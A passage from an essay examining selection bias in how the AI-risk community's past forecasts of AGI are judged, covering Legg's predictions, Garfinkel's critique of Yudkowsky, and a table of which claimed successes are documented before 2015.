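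This kind of survivorship is a concern with AI forecasts because there have been so many. The 95 dates for human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala collected were so widely scattered that a few would look impressive whenever it arrived. Legg's date now attracts attention partly because it still looks plausible. But he also gave reasons for it and made shorter-range predictions. These had a mixed record, but they show a much better understanding of where AI was going than a lucky date would.

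Forecasts of slower progress from within the community get much less attention. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) appeared on a website about s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). It argued that if AGI were close, there should be groundbreaking progress all the time, yet nothing comparable to AlphaGo's victory had happened in more than two years. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a few months later. The argument was reasonable and came from someone very worried about the future, but people are unlikely to quote it as an example of the community's foresight.

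The same selection affects people. Much of Matthews's case rests on three people he picked after they had succeeded. A fairer test would follow everyone at the conference where he met them, including those who bet on something else or spent years on research that nobody now uses.

### Critics choose their examples too

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* calls its examples of failed predictions "cherry-picked", and Garfinkel explained how he chose them. He thought newcomers to the community already knew about Yudkowsky's contributions but not his mistakes, so he wrote about the mistakes. He had first planned to argue that some dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He picked the examples that immediately came to mind, then realised he wasn't sure he could defend the larger claim.

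One reader complained that the neutral title made the post sound like a balanced assessment. Garfinkel replied that he had chosen a bland title to avoid inflaming the argument, and accepted that this might have been a mistake. He defended his use of old examples by saying that people can judge old predictions more clearly because the outcomes are known. This is true, but it also means his list draws heavily on what Yudkowsky believed at about twenty.

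A list of failures can refute the claim that a forecaster is always right, but it can't show how often the forecaster is wrong, because it leaves out the successes. A critic could fill an essay with ten failed predictions from someone who got thirty others right.

Defenders of the community do the same to mainstream experts. Examples include Bregman's choice of Zitron, who got nearly everything wrong, and lists of foolish quotations by eminent scientists. These lists often include Wilbur Wright's admission that in 1901, two years before his first powered flight, he told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The lists show that experts can be badly wrong about a technology that is only a few years away, but they leave out the experts who correctly said that a technology was decades away. For example, anyone who told Drexler or Yudkowsky in the 1990s that atomic assemblers wouldn't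 arrive by 2013 was right.

### What was on paper before 2015

Defenders of the community have a good reply to much of this. Memory can't create a dated public post, a career or an investment. If somebody wrote in 2009 that AGI would probably arrive in the 2020s, it doesn't matter what that person remembers now. Several of the community's successes pass this test, at least for some of its members, but the most relevant one doesn't:

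| Claimed success | Evidence from before 2015 | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Took AGI and its dangers seriously early | The Singularity Institute's founding in 2000; the 2008 debate; *Superintelligence* | Yes |
| Expected AGI around the late 2020s | Legg's 2009 forecast | Yes as a forecast, though still unresolved |
| Expected learning systems to lead to AGI | Legg's posts and his work at DeepMind | Yes, for Legg |
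| Expected one AI design to learn many jobs | Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate | Yes |
| Warned that neural networks would be hard to make safe | Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter | Yes, as a warning about danger |
| Foresaw that enlarging language models would produce general abilities | No clear example | No |

Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" document comes closest to filling the gap in the last row, but he wrote it a few years too late. Public knowledge of its date and reception comes mostly from his own later interviews, and Legg's interviews show that such accounts can become much tidier over time.

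People's careers and donations show that they were sincere, but often reveal little about what they expected. A programmer who joined the Singularity Institute in 2005 risked a career on the importance of AI, but also on the idea that people would write a mind by hand. Investments can be more specific. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who both donated to the institute, were also early investors in DeepMind. Their investments are better evidence of foresight than their donations, because DeepMind was building systems that learned. But startup investors expect most of the companies they back to fail, so the investments don't show that either man thought DeepMind would probably succeed.

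Selection also affects dated documents, because somebody has to choose which ones to read. The posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged in 2008 fill a book, and readers can find foresight or foolishness on both sides. Yudkowsky's warning about neural networks came up in the argument over his record because a LessWrong user happened to be rereading the chapter it appears in. In the same passage, he warns just as seriously about evolutionary programming, which improves programs by random variation and selection. People rarely mention that warning, because the method didn't lead to today's AI.

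Legg's admirers and critics have less room to choose the version of his forecast that suits them, because he restated it on his blog at the end of each year, whether or not that year's events had supported it.
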